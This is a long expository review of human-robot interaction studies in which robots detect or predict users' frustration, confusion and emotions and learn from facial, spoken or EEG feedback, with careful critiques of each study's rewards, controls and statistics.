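The videos were more surprising, because the frustrated group smiled and laughed more. With the first robot, the share of people who laughed at least once was about 50 percentage points higher in that group, although with so few participants the real difference could be anywhere from 17 to 82 points. A robot rewarded for smiles and laughter, as one of the joke-telling robots was, would have learned to drop the ball more often.

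However, the two groups had different numbers of occasions to laugh. If everybody had a 15% chance of laughing in each round that went wrong, 77% of people would laugh at least once in nine such rounds and only 28% in two. That 49-point gap is about as large as the one in the experiment, even though the calculation ignores frustration. The videos are therefore good evidence that people laugh when a robot fails, but much weaker evidence that they laugh more when they are more frustrated.

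Some negative signs correlated with the frustration ratings, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.50. These were rolling the eyes and twisting the mouth with the first robot, and included drawing the eyebrows together, shaking the head and breathing out with the second. The list changed within one session, which is not encouraging for anyone building a detector. These correlations combine both groups, so the number of errors may partly explain them too.

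Weidemann and Rußwinkel also recorded heartbeat, skin conductance and muscle tension but left the analysis for later, so their results do not show whether these signals could have separated the groups. People who reported more frustration also reported more arousal, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.56. This makes it plausible that frustrated people sweat more, but people also sweat more when they are having fun.

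Participants' actions may be more useful to a robot than their facial expressions, because an attempt to correct the robot shows that the robot is the problem, which no facial expression does. When the gripper stayed open or closed, participants could see what was wrong and often tried to correct it, for example by offering a ball of the other colour. When the robot took the ball and then dropped it, they could not make sense of the error and usually reacted only with their faces.

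### Confusion

Someone who is stuck may be confused rather than frustrated, and so need an explanation. A frustrated person may already understand the problem but be unable to do anything about it. Li and Ross (2023), in *Invoking and identifying task-oriented interlocutor confusion in human-robot interaction*, describe how confusion can lead to frustration. People in productive confusion know they are confused and are still trying to work things out. If they cannot, the confusion becomes unproductive, and they may become frustrated or bored and stop taking part.

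In the experiment, Pepper gave word problems to 81 people while an experimenter controlled it from the next room. Everyone answered four clear questions, then four made confusing by complexity, contradictions, missing information or false feedback. For 41 of the participants, Pepper offered help after two wrong answers, then spoke more slowly and went through the problem step by step. For the other 40, it just repeated the question until they wanted to give up.

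The clearest signal was how long participants paused before answering. On a measure rescaled from 0 to 1, the pause rose from 0.04 for clear questions to 0.15 for confusing ones in the group that could get help, and from 0.02 to 0.09 in the other group. Participants' gaze covered a somewhat narrower range when Pepper gave them no help. Their head position changed very slightly, and their vocal pitch did not change measurably.

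Facial expressions revealed little about confusion. In the group without help, software classified 26% of the images taken during clear questions as happy, and 27% of those taken during confusing ones. In the group with help, the figures were 11% and 14%. Both groups answered the same clear questions, so confusion does not explain the gap between 26% and 11%, which is far larger than the change within either group. A detector would have to know what each user's face normally looks like.

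Here too, time may explain some of the changes, because the confusing questions always came last, when people had stood in front of the robot for longer. Li and Ross compared confusing questions with clear ones but did not test whether signals differed between people who got help and those who did not. A robot therefore cannot use their results to tell when confusion is turning into frustration. Pepper's rule for offering help depended on two wrong answers, which a robot can count without a camera.

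### Planning around frustration without sensing it

All these methods require the robot to be near the user, but people can also become frustrated because the robot isn't there. In *RoboButler* (2025), Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues consider an office robot that brings people medicine, sandwiches and parcels at agreed times. The recipients move around the building, so the robot has to find them. It cannot see their faces while it looks, so it calculates their frustration instead of measuring it.

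The calculation follows an old idea in psychology that frustration builds up for as long as something blocks a person's goal. For an errand of medium importance, the formula comes to

F = (αᵈ − 1) / (α − 1)

where d is the delay in seconds beyond the agreed time, and α is 1.21 minus 0.02 times the user's tolerance, a number from 1 to 10. The first second of delay adds one point of frustration, and each further second adds α times as much as the one before. For the most tolerant users, α is 1.01 and frustration grows almost evenly. For the least tolerant, α is 1.19 and it soon shoots up. Frustration also rises faster when the errand is more important. At 100 points, the user gives up on the robot.

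According to this formula, the most tolerant users wait about 70 seconds past the agreed time, and the least tolerant about 17. These numbers are not realistic, since hardly anyone would abandon a sandwich because it was 17 seconds late, but the shape of the curve may be. Gucsi and colleagues chose the limit of 100 arbitrarily. They also assumed that each user's tolerance never changes and is available to the robot in advance.

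The robot keeps a table with the probability of finding each person in each place at each time of day, and updates it whenever it comes across someone. To decide where a person probably is, it uses a method called upper confidence bounds, which gives each place a score:

score = p + √(ln n / 4m)

p is the share of visits on which the robot found the person there, m is the number of visits to that place, and n is the number of visits to all places. The full version reduces the second term for places where the results vary little. Suppose the robot has found Alice in her office on six of ten visits and in the break room on one of two. The office gets 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and the break room gets 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The robot tries the break room because it has made too few visits there to rule it out.

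It then has to choose a route, which the researchers treat as a knapsack problem. In the classic version, you pack the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are places, each place's value is the chance of finding the person there, its weight is the frustration caused by the trip, and the limit is 100. One version of the program plans the whole route at once, another plans it in stages, and a third takes the shortest path to the most likely place.

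Gucsi and colleagues tested the system in a simulated seven-room office, with eight errands a day for twenty days and movement patterns taken from recordings of real people. The shortest-path version completed about 40% of its errands at first and near 90% by the end, almost as good as a robot given everyone's true habits. On most days, the shortest-path and staged versions took 160 to 200 seconds on average to find people, compared with 310 for a random search. Estimated frustration was up to 75% lower than with another standard learning method.

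The researchers used the same formula to guide the robot and to evaluate it, so that last figure shows only that the robot could plan well if people behaved as the formula assumes. They left tests with real users to future work.

The same group, Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues, did test a related model on people in *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*. A robot handed over foam blocks that stood for burger ingredients and had to learn the order in which each person wanted them. The model added up the frustration that the robot's questions and wrong moves were expected to cause, giving less weight to older ones, and the robot chose the action expected to cause the least. Two other versions ignored frustration, and one of them always asked for instructions.

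The 17 participants with usable data reported less frustration with the frustration-aware robot (p = 0.041). They also finished 9% sooner and needed 21% fewer spoken exchanges. The other four questionnaire measures showed no significant difference. Participants' own reports of frustration are much better evidence than a simulation. But people might prefer any robot that asks fewer needless questions and finishes sooner, whatever formula it uses. To test the formula itself, researchers would have to compare the frustration it predicted for each round with what the participant reported afterwards.

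### Sensing compared with predicting

Predicting frustration lets a robot act before it occurs. If the robot predicts that a fourth question will annoy someone, it can skip the question, whereas a sensor detects the annoyance only after the robot has asked. If the person is already leaving by then, a correct reading is of little use. The robot can also identify the reasons for its prediction, because it calculates the prediction from its own delays, questions and mistakes. This method doesn't require anyone to wear electrodes.

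A robot that relies on prediction can use only the factors its designers thought of. The office robot cannot take into account that Alice has already eaten and doesn't care about the sandwich, and it treats any two users with the same tolerance identically. Without feedback it cannot detect that its formula is wrong, so it will make the same mistake every day. A sensor responds to the person who is there, including to causes that no designer foresaw, although it cannot identify them.

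The two approaches could offset some of each other's faults. Weidemann and Rußwinkel concluded from the laughter in their videos that a robot should interpret facial expressions only in context. A robot's record of its own errors provides much of that context, so a smile straight after a dropped ball should not count as praise. Gucsi and colleagues have published more than six hours of recordings from the burger sessions, including data on faces and posture, so other researchers could check whether visible reactions improve on the formula's predictions.

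A robot assisting the man at the shelf could count his failed attempts and its own interruptions, and use his body signals as a check. If he tenses up after his third failed attempt, the shelf is the most likely cause. If everything seems to be going well when he tenses up, the reading may be a false alarm, or the cause may be something the robot has not detected. That would be a good moment to ask him, and asking only at such moments would burden him far less than asking constantly.

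## A chess companion and a language tutor that learn from children's faces

A robot that plays a game with someone can use a record of the game to help interpret the player's face. If a girl frowns just after losing her queen, the loss is the most likely reason. Researchers in the European project LIREC, which ran from 2008 to 2012, built a chess companion that combined such a record with camera images.

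*Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes iCat, a desktop robot cat from Philips that could smile and frown, playing chess against primary school children on an electronic chessboard. It had no arms, so it called out its moves and the children moved its pieces. It reacted to each of the children's own moves with a facial expression, and when a child seemed unhappy, it tried to help or cheer them up. It used its own estimates of each child's mood to learn which kind of help suited that child.

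### Estimating a chess player's mood

Castellano, Leite and colleagues (2010) had found that children playing chess with iCat smiled and looked at it more when they had positive feelings. The mood detector therefore used the probability that the child was smiling and where the child was looking. It also used the state of the game and whether the child's position was getting better or worse. A support vector machine, the method used in the basketball study, turned these inputs into probabilities that the child's mood was positive, neutral or negative.

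Castellano, Gunes and colleagues report in *Multimodal Affect Recognition for Naturalistic Human-Computer and Human-Robot Interactions* that the detector chose the right one of the three moods 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time if the moods were equally common, so the detector clearly picked up something. The test was hard because the recordings came from children playing with iCat at a school and a chess club, and their expressions were spontaneous and often slight. Many other detectors had learned from actors, whose expressions are much easier to recognise.

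As in the basketball study, the labels treated as correct did not come from the children. Researchers usually have observers label short clips because, as Castellano and colleagues point out, a questionnaire at the end misses what a child felt at a particular move, and children may struggle to label their feelings from a video afterwards.

A detector that uses information about the game can also score well just by assuming that children who are ahead are happy, if observers who can see the board assume the same. Both could then mistake a bored child who is winning easily for a happy one.

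### Four kinds of support and a bandit

The robot's supportive behaviours fell into four groups, which the researchers took from work on how people support each other. At the end of the 2014 study, they asked children to put four cards with examples in order of preference:

| Kind of support | What iCat did | Children's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Esteem | Praised a move or told the child not to worry about a bad one | 1 |
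| Emotional | Said that it understood, or that it still believed in the child | 2 |
| Information | Offered to suggest a move, or pointed out a mistake | 3 |
| Tangible help | Played a bad move on purpose, offered to restart the exercise, or made a joke | 4 |

The group treated the choice between kinds of support as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts wants to win as much as possible, but any coin spent testing a new machine can't be spent on the one that has paid best so far. iCat chose among kinds of support instead of machines, and its reward was the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a positive mood. If the estimate was 0.40 before the robot praised the child and 0.55 afterwards, the reward for praise was 0.15.

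Exp3, a bandit algorithm in two later robot tutors, shows how such a program can make its choices. It gives each option a weight w, which starts at 1, and picks option i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − g) × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) + g / 4

where g sets how much the robot explores. The g / 4 at the end keeps every option in play, however badly it has done. When the chosen option brings a reward x between 0 and 1, the program updates its weight:

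new wᵢ = wᵢ × e^(g × x / 4pᵢ)

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for some options being tried less often than others. All four options start at 25%. With g at 0.2, if the robot tries praise and gets a reward of 0.5, the weight of praise rises to 1.105 and its probability to 26.5%. A single lucky result therefore changes little, which is sensible when rewards are noisy, but it takes many results for the robot to develop a clear preference.

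A bandit in this basic form learns only which option works best on average. It treats praise after a clever move the same as praise after a blunder. It therefore has only four numbers to learn and trains quickly, but a child may want praise in one situation and advice in another.

The reward may also have favoured some kinds of support for the wrong reason. When iCat gave away its queen on purpose, the child's position improved. The detector used the state of the game as an input, so the estimated probability of a positive mood could rise even if the child's face did not change. Praise could not raise the estimate in this way because it does not change the position. This error could have been serious, because deliberate bad moves belong to the group of supports that the children ranked last.

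Another problem is that positive rewards are weak evidence that iCat's support worked, because the robot offered it when a child's mood seemed negative. Very low readings tend to be followed by higher ones whatever the robot does, partly because some of the low readings are mistakes, so a useless remark would often seem to have cheered the child up. This should raise the rewards for all four kinds of support about equally, so it would do little to distort the robot's choice among them.

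### What the children said about iCat

In a study published in 2012, the group tested three versions of iCat on 40 children aged 8 to 10 at a school. The neutral version did not respond to the children's moods. The random-empathic version responded with a kind of support picked at random, and the adaptive version used the bandit to choose. The researchers then interviewed the children.

Children who had met an empathic robot generally saw their robot more positively than those who had met the neutral one. Castellano and colleagues write in a summary of their school studies that children also felt more engaged with the empathic robot and saw it as more of a friend. But the researchers warned that designers should choose empathic behaviour carefully, because the wrong kind can have the opposite effect.

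The comparison with the neutral robot shows that children like a robot that responds to them. Testing whether the learning helped requires comparing the adaptive robot with the random-empathic one, and splitting 40 children into three groups leaves only about 13 in each. If half of all children would call either robot a good friend, a gap as large as eight children in one group against five in the other would arise by chance about a third of the time. The study could therefore have detected only a very large benefit from learning.

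Interviews are better at revealing how children interpret a robot's behaviour, which is hard to predict. In the 2014 study, Leite and colleagues asked children for the weirdest thing iCat had said or done. Six of the 16 mentioned something in the game, and one said, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" These children had taken the robot's help for a mistake. Another seven named its joke about being lucky in love and unlucky in chess. The robot had only two jokes, which it repeated over the five weeks.

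This later study looked at whether children would stay interested. Sixteen children aged 8 and 9 at a Portuguese school played one chess exercise with iCat each week for five weeks, for about 20 minutes at a time. The robot greeted them by name and remembered who had won the last game. In an earlier study with an iCat that only showed emotions about its own position in the game, children's ratings of several aspects of the robot had dropped over five sessions. This time, ratings of engagement, helpfulness and the robot's social presence were about the same in the fifth week as in the first. Engagement was measured by a questionnaire, with statements such as "playing with iCat was fun". By the end, the children also felt somewhat more strongly that they and the robot affected each other's behaviour.

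Leite and colleagues treated the overlap between the confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true averages plausibly lie, as strong evidence that the ratings had not changed. But with 16 children these intervals tend to be wide, so they overlap easily. The evidence would have been more convincing if the researchers had decided in advance how large a drop would matter, then shown that the data ruled out a drop of that size. They also tested only one version of the robot, so its memory, facial expressions or supportive remarks could explain the stable ratings, and the bandit may have contributed nothing.

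The ratings were also suspiciously high. All 16 children gave the top score to the statements that iCat accepted them for who they were and that they could count on it. On all nine questions about support, iCat outscored the friends and classmates whom 416 American children had rated in an earlier survey. But those children were 13 on average, and older children rate less generously. Leite and colleagues mention children's tendency to please adults and the pressure to behave well at school. When the researchers asked for the three things they liked least about the robot, children often said something about its body, such as that it should have arms, which is probably easier to tell an adult than that the robot is annoying.

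The children's preference for praise is more believable because the cards forced them to choose, but it doesn't show whether praise improved their chess.

### A Spanish game with a furry robot

Two years after the chess study, a group at the MIT Media Lab used facial expressions to train a robot that helped children learn a second language. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues describe their work with children aged 3 to 5 in three preschool classrooms near Boston. The robot, Tega, is furry and the size of a teddy bear, with an animated face on a smartphone screen. It sat across a table from the child, and together they played a tablet game about a trip to Spain.

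A cartoon toucan on the tablet taught the Spanish words. Tega acted as a fellow learner, giving hints and encouragement and reacting emotionally to what happened. This division let the researchers change Tega's emotional reactions without changing the lesson. The robot worked without a human operator, in a room where other children were going about their day. A divider and headphones shielded the player from the noise.

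Tega's learning was more ambitious than a bandit's because it took the situation into account. It described each moment by four facts:

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Valence of the child's face | Negative, medium, positive |
| Engagement, according to the face software | Low, high |
| Whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds | Yes, no |
| Whether the last answer was correct | Yes, no |

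Together these give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 situations, or states. Whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time, Tega chose one of seven actions. Six were emotional reactions, such as an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", a laugh, a look of frustration, or a yawn with the words "I'm tired." The seventh was to show no emotional reaction.

The robot kept a table with a value for each action in each state, 168 values in all. A value estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the robot takes that action in that state. The program updated the table with a method called SARSA, named after the five things it uses: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the next action. The rule is

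new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the current value, r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ is the discount for later rewards and α is the learning rate. Suppose the value of laughing after a wrong answer is 120. Tega laughs and gets a reward of 66, and the value of what it does next is 130. If γ is 0.5, the result suggests that laughing is worth 66 + 65 = 131. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot moves halfway there, to 125.5. The researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.5 in the first session to 0.1 in the fifth, so later experiences changed the table less.

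They also reduced the amount of trial and error over the sessions. Tega chose its actions at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second, and 25% from the third onwards. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest value.

### A reward made of facial movements

The reward came from Affdex, commercial software that analysed the child's face through a smartphone next to the robot. It gave a valence score from −100 to 100 and an engagement score from 0 to 100. Tega's reward was a weighted sum:

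r = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first term converts valence to the same scale of 0 to 100. With a valence of 50 and an engagement of 60, the reward is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 60 = 66. With a valence of 0 and an engagement of 80, it is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The robot would therefore receive a slightly higher reward when a child's face was neutral but scored high on engagement than when the child was clearly pleased but less engaged.

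Whether that is reasonable depends on what "engagement" means. Affectiva, the company behind Affdex, defined it as facial muscle activity, or how expressive the face is, so it did not measure attention to the game or willingness to continue. A child thinking hard about the word for "monkey" may have an almost motionless face, and if valence and engagement are both 0, the robot receives only 20 points. It receives 70 if valence is −50 and engagement is 100, as might happen when a child makes a disgusted face at the toucan.

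A smile raises both scores, so in practice the reward mostly favoured lively, smiling faces. That is a reasonable goal for a playmate but a riskier one for a tutor, because children often have to be quiet and concentrate to learn. Tega also recorded whether the child was using the tablet and answering correctly, which are better signs of attention. But it used this information only to recognise the situation, so a correct answer would not have raised the reward unless it made the child's face livelier.

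The software also produced scores only when it detected a face. The phone may have detected faces less reliably when children bent over the tablet than when they looked up at the robot, so the readings may have over-represented moments when children were attending to Tega rather than to the Spanish words.

### Seven points up, eighteen points down

Thirty-four children took part over two months, for up to seven sessions of several minutes each. The researchers excluded seven who did not complete three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. Of the remaining 18 children, nine interacted with the robot that learned and nine with a robot that kept its initial policy throughout.

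Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 points with the other robot. The 25-point difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but with so few children, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 43 points. The 7-point rise had a standard error of 6, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the learning robot prevented a decline is stronger than the evidence that it made children happier. The two groups' average valence did not differ significantly in either the first or the last session.

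Gordon and colleagues chose valence as their outcome after comparing the children's facial responses in the ten seconds before and after each of Tega's gestures. Valence rose when the robot nodded, leaned forward with interest or made a happy noise, and it fell sharply when the robot acted sad. Engagement changed significantly only after a yawn, when it fell. Valence rose after the yawn, perhaps because the children found it funny. The researchers therefore expected personalisation to affect valence but not engagement. This inference is sensible, but the result would be more convincing if they had chosen valence before examining data from the same children.

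It also exposes a problem with the reward, since engagement made up 60% of it but Tega's gestures hardly affected engagement. Most of the reward may therefore have varied for unrelated reasons, such as how expressive the child was that day, leaving the robot to learn the effect of its behaviour from the rest.

Tega had 168 values to learn and only a few minutes per session, so its table was, unsurprisingly, still changing after seven sessions. The final tables differed greatly from child to child, which the researchers took as evidence that the robot had adapted to each one. But the tables would have differed even if all nine children had been identical, because Tega tried out actions at random, especially in the first two sessions, when it also learned fastest. As with Robovie, a comparison group in which the robot used what it had learned from a different child would have shown whether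 adapting to the individual mattered.

The software did not detect a sustained negative mood in any of the children, so Tega could not learn how to respond to one. A third of the states in its table involved negative valence, and in all of these it kept the policy its designers had given it. The children may have been content, or preschoolers who are fed up with a robot may go quiet instead of scowling. Either way, two months of training did not prepare the robot for an upset child, which is when a wrong response would matter most.

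The comparison robot's fixed policy was to mirror the child's mood, with a bias towards negative emotions when the child was wrong or not paying attention. Over seven sessions, children may well have tired of a robot that tended to look glum after mistakes, and this could explain much of the 18-point fall. The learning robot started with the same policy but behaved far more randomly. A third robot that chose its reactions at random would have shown whether the children were responding to the robot's learning or just to variety.

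### The same signal as target and test

The strongest reason for caution is that Gordon and colleagues used the same software to train the robot and to judge it. Tega's reward included the valence score, and success meant raising that score. If Affdex mistook a certain grimace for a smile, the robot could learn to provoke that grimace, and the evaluation would count it as happiness. The result shows that a robot can influence the score in a busy classroom, which was not obvious beforehand, but not how closely the score followed the children's feelings. The basketball study had a similar weakness, although a person, not a program, gave the final ratings.

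To get an independent answer, the researchers could have shown the videos to observers who did not know which robot each child had met, or let the children choose between another game with Tega and some other activity. Best of all, they could have compared how much Spanish the two groups learned.

The researchers tested the children's vocabulary before and after the games by showing them four pictures and asking them to touch the one that matched a Spanish word. The children learned some words, particularly those that came up most often, such as "blue", "monkey" and "clean". But the researchers reported this result for all the children together and did not compare the learning robot with the fixed one on vocabulary. The study therefore provides no evidence that reading children's faces makes a robot a better tutor.

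Park and colleagues, who included members of the Tega team, made that comparison in a 2019 literacy study. It ran for three months in schools with 67 children aged 4 to 6, all bilingual or still learning English. In the personalised group, a robot and a child told each other stories, and the robot used the child's emotional cues and language progress to learn which stories to choose. A second group had a robot with a fixed sequence of stories, and a third had no robot. The personalised group learned and remembered more of the target words, and used more of the target sentence structures, than the other two groups.

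This is much better evidence of a benefit, because the children had to produce or recognise language, not just smile. However, it does not show that the emotional cues were responsible. The robot also took account of each child's language skills, and matching stories to a child's level would probably help even if the robot never looked at the child's face. Comparing it with a robot that learned from language progress alone would have tested whether the emotional cues contributed.

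Not every empathic robot has improved learning. Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues (2019) had groups of students play an educational game about sustainability with an autonomous empathic robot in their classroom for two months. The students made more sustainable choices in the game over time but showed no significant learning gains.

Outcomes other than test scores can also be independent of the detector. In *Learning on the Job* (2022), a robot gave tours of a museum in Lincoln, England, and a program estimated visitors' engagement in real time to provide the robot's reward. After the robot had explored for a couple of months, visitors looked at 22.8% more items and were 30% more likely to finish the tour than under its initial fixed policy. Visitors can walk away from a tour they dislike, so completion is a sound measure even if the engagement detector is flawed. However, if the two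 policies ran at different times, a change in the kind of visitor could explain some of the improvement.

### A robot that could learn to taunt

Later tutors combined more signals. In *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots*, Ahmad, Gao and colleagues (2021) had the small humanoid NAO play snakes and ladders with children at a school. Each snake was a chance to learn a word of ROILA, an artificial language for talking to robots. Cameras and microphones recorded the children's gaze, facial expressions, gestures and spoken replies, and the researchers combined these into a measure of social engagement, which served as the reward for an Exp3 bandit algorithm. The algorithm chose whether the robot's next comment would be encouraging, critical or neutral.

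The robot also stored emotional moments from earlier games. Every ten seconds, software estimated how happy, sad, angry, frightened or neutral the child looked. When something important happened in the game, the program averaged the last six estimates and picked the strongest emotion. The robot used the result in its comments, for instance telling a sad-looking child not to worry because he had met three snakes last time and still won. Averaging over a minute reduces the effect of brief errors but may also miss brief emotions. For example, a child who was cheerful for 50 seconds and then met a snake could still be classed as happy.

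The critical comments could be harsh. When a snake appeared near the end of the board, the robot might say it was happy because the child might lose. The researchers included such remarks because some children might prefer a competitive opponent. But if a child stared indignantly at the robot and answered back, both reactions could count as engagement, and the robot would learn to taunt that child more often. Robovie made a similar error when it interpreted participant 3's staring as comfort. Ahmad and colleagues did not ask the children which style they preferred, so they had no direct check on what the robot learned.

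Engagement held steady or increased over the four sessions, and the children's spoken responses rose by 11.8% on average from the first to the last. The school's timetable left no room for a control group, so the researchers compared the results with those of their earlier study, in which NAO followed fixed rules. In the new study, the children looked at the robot for longer, while their memory for the words was broadly similar, though better in some sessions. Comparing separate studies gives only weak evidence, but a clearer gain in attention than in vocabulary is what one would expect from a reward based on engagement.

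### When personalisation did not help

In *When robot personalisation does not help*, Gao, Barendregt and colleagues tested whether choosing support with a bandit is better than choosing it at random, a question iCat's designers had left open. The participants were 24 adults, all university students or researchers, who learned to solve nonograms, puzzles in which numbers indicate which squares of a grid to fill in. When someone seemed stuck, the humanoid robot Pepper offered the same four kinds of support as iCat. An Exp3 bandit chose the kind of support for half the participants, and the robot chose at random for the other half.

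The reward combined how fast people solved the puzzles with their spoken reactions, and did not use their faces. The researchers had asked them to say "thank you" when they liked a comment and to ignore it otherwise, so the thanks were explicit feedback. The result still matters for robots that learn from faces, because such a robot could also learn a person's preferences correctly without any benefit.

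Everyone solved puzzles faster after the sessions with Pepper. The improvement was about 20% larger in the random group, but the difference was far from significant. Gao and colleagues conclude that people were more efficient with the more varied robot, but their data do not support this. They also found no significant difference in overall ratings of engagement, help, encouragement or emotional connection. People in the random group gave higher scores on one question about engagement, but with eleven questions, at least one would differ significantly by chance about 40% of the time if the answers were unrelated.

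Surprisingly, participants' stated preferences matched the random robot's behaviour better than the personalised robot's. After the session, participants rated each kind of support from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each kind's share of the ratings with how often the robot had chosen it. They took the result as a sign that people might prefer variety.

This comparison puts a robot that learns at a disadvantage. Suppose someone rates the four kinds of support 4, 4, 3 and 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by the new total gives shares of 25%, 25%, 17% and 33%. A random robot uses each kind 25% of the time, which puts it at a distance of only 0.08 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is a perfect match. A robot that has correctly identified the person's favourite and uses it 70% of the time, with 10% for each of the others, is at a distance of 0.27. It scores worse because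 it has learned what the person likes best. People who rate several kinds of support fairly highly will almost always seem to prefer the random robot.

It is still plausible that people like variety. A bandit algorithm assumes that an option works about as well the twentieth time as the first, which probably isn't true of encouragement. The children who played with iCat tired of its jokes, and the Tega robot that kept learning and experimenting did better than the one with a fixed policy. A language model could now phrase the same kind of support differently each time, so a robot could settle on encouragement without repeating itself. But people may tire of constant encouragement however it is worded. In that case, the program's description of the situation should include how often it has recently used each kind of support.

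Gao and colleagues also suspected that some participants' thanks to the robot did not reflect their real preferences. Participants had a simple way to give feedback and clear instructions on when to use it, but people also say "thank you" out of habit when someone has just offered them help.

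## Comparing involuntary feedback with spoken feedback and hand-written rewards

iCat and Tega learned from children's faces, while Gao and colleagues' Pepper learned from puzzle times and a spoken "thank you". These robots did different jobs for different people, so their results can't show which source of feedback teaches a robot best. To find out, researchers have to keep the robot, the task and the users the same and change only where the reward comes from.

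### A waiter that watches or listens

In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes (2022) made this comparison with a humanoid robot waiter. Like Robovie, it had to learn where to stand and how to move when it approached a person.

The researchers first surveyed people online about how a waiter should approach a customer, and the robot learned an initial policy from their answers. This pre-training spares customers the clumsiest part of the robot's trial and error. However, onlookers and users can judge a robot differently, and a policy based on many people's opinions won't suit every customer.

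Two versions of the robot then kept learning from the customer. In the face version, a program estimated the customer's emotional state from facial behaviour and turned the estimate into a reward. In the speech version, the reward came from the customer's spoken replies. If the robot came too close, the face version might learn this from a frown, and the speech version from "could you move back a bit?"

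Twenty-one people met both versions, as well as a robot that kept its pre-trained policy and one that behaved at random. Everyone rated all four, so a generous participant raised every robot's scores. Participants rated both adaptive robots as more enjoyable and more sociable than the other two, and their positions as more appropriate. The random robot rules out a simple liking for variety, which could have explained some of Tega's results. But a waiter that moves at random will sometimes stand in very odd places, so a robot that made small random changes to the pre-trained policy would have been a stronger control.

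In *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Gunes and Churamani (2023) report that participants rated the speech version significantly higher than the facial-expression version on one point, understanding and adapting to what they said. Gunes and Churamani conclude that a robot with a task to do needs explicit feedback about the task as well as emotional signals. This is plausible, but the rating is weak evidence for it. Only the speech version learned from the participants' words, so the face version would have done badly on that question even if it had learned exactly where to stand.

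Measuring how far each robot ended up from the spot where the customer wanted it, as Robovie's researchers did, would be more informative. The Cambridge group recorded customers' faces and replies with all four robots, although each adaptive robot learned from only one of these signals. The recordings could show how often a customer's expression and reply to the same action matched. If they nearly always matched, a robot could rely on the face whenever the customer said nothing.

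### When speech has the advantage

Spoken feedback suits a robot waiter particularly well. Customers usually want something specific, such as a glass of water or to be left alone, and can say so in a few words, whereas a frown only shows that something is wrong. People are also used to telling waiters what they want, so they may be franker with a robot waiter than with a robot that has just tried to cheer them up. Their facial expressions are often reactions to somebody else. If a customer laughs at a friend's joke just as the robot arrives, the version that reads faces will take the laugh as approval.

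Emotional signals may be more useful when the conversation is about feelings. Gunes and Churamani describe a study in which 20 people tried three versions of a robot wellbeing coach. One followed a script, one adapted to people's emotional expressions in a general way, and one kept adjusting to the individual. Participants clearly preferred the last version and rated it significantly better at understanding how they felt. The study did not include a coach that learned from spoken feedback, so it can't show whether such a coach would have done better.

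The speech version of the robot waiter might be useless to a man with aphasia, because it gets no reward from a customer who says nothing. But he could still give explicit feedback by nodding, waving the robot away or pressing a button, so he would not have to depend on involuntary signals. The Cambridge study changed two things at once, because the feedback in its speech version was both deliberate and verbal. For people who speak little, comparing facial expressions with deliberate gestures would be more useful.

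Disabled people interviewed for *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted considerable deliberate control over a robot that would help them eat with others. They wanted it to adapt during the meal, but also to let them show it some of their preferences in advance. One suggested a "teaching mode" combining several ways of communicating. Participants also thought the robot should learn to recognise their voice, so that it could tell their instructions from table conversation. Another participant did not want the robot to know about their disabilities, which would be hard to respect if sensors constantly measured the user's body.

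### Teaching a robot arm with brain responses

Of the involuntary signals, error-related potentials come closest to a rating of a single action, because they appear within a fraction of a second of a person noticing an error. In Bremen in 2017, Kim and colleagues used them to train a simulated robot, as a first step towards using them with a real one. In the second part of the study, seven people steered a real robot arm with three hand gestures, in any order they liked. The arm could move left, right or forward, and had to learn which movement belonged to which gesture. The reward was 0 if the detector found an error potential after a movement, and 1 otherwise. The detector's balanced accuracy averaged 90%, ranging from 73% to 98%, and the arm moved correctly in 92% of its 60 actions.

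The robot learned less from the brain signals than these figures suggest. Before each session, the researchers had shown the learning program every gesture three times, with simulated feedback that was always right, so it had already learned much of the task before it received feedback from brain signals. The arm then made only four to seven mistakes per person. One participant's detection rate of 50% therefore represents three errors detected out of six. The method also demanded a lot of participants, who wore 64 electrodes and watched the arm for about 48 minutes to provide training data for the detector.

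A follow-up by the same group, *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*, provides better evidence. Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner had eight people add a fourth gesture partway through, and tested the arm with and without pre-training. Without pre-training, the arm made many mistakes in the first third of the session and significantly fewer after that, even though it had a new gesture to learn. This improvement had to come from the brain signals, since the arm had no other feedback.

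The arm also made more mistakes in sessions where the detector made more mistakes. The correlation was 0.89 without pre-training and 0.68 with it. The researchers took this as a sign that learning depends on the quality of the detector, especially without pre-training. That is probably true, but a robot that learns badly also causes its detector to make more mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 40% of errors and raises a false alarm after 10% of correct actions. Over 90 actions, it will be wrong about 12 times if the arm makes 10 errors, and about 21 times if the arm makes 40.

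### Recorded brains and a simulated arm

Eight years later, a group at Korea University in Seoul gave a robot a harder task, in which it had to learn a continuous movement rather than choose between three options. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, published in July 2025, a simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread.

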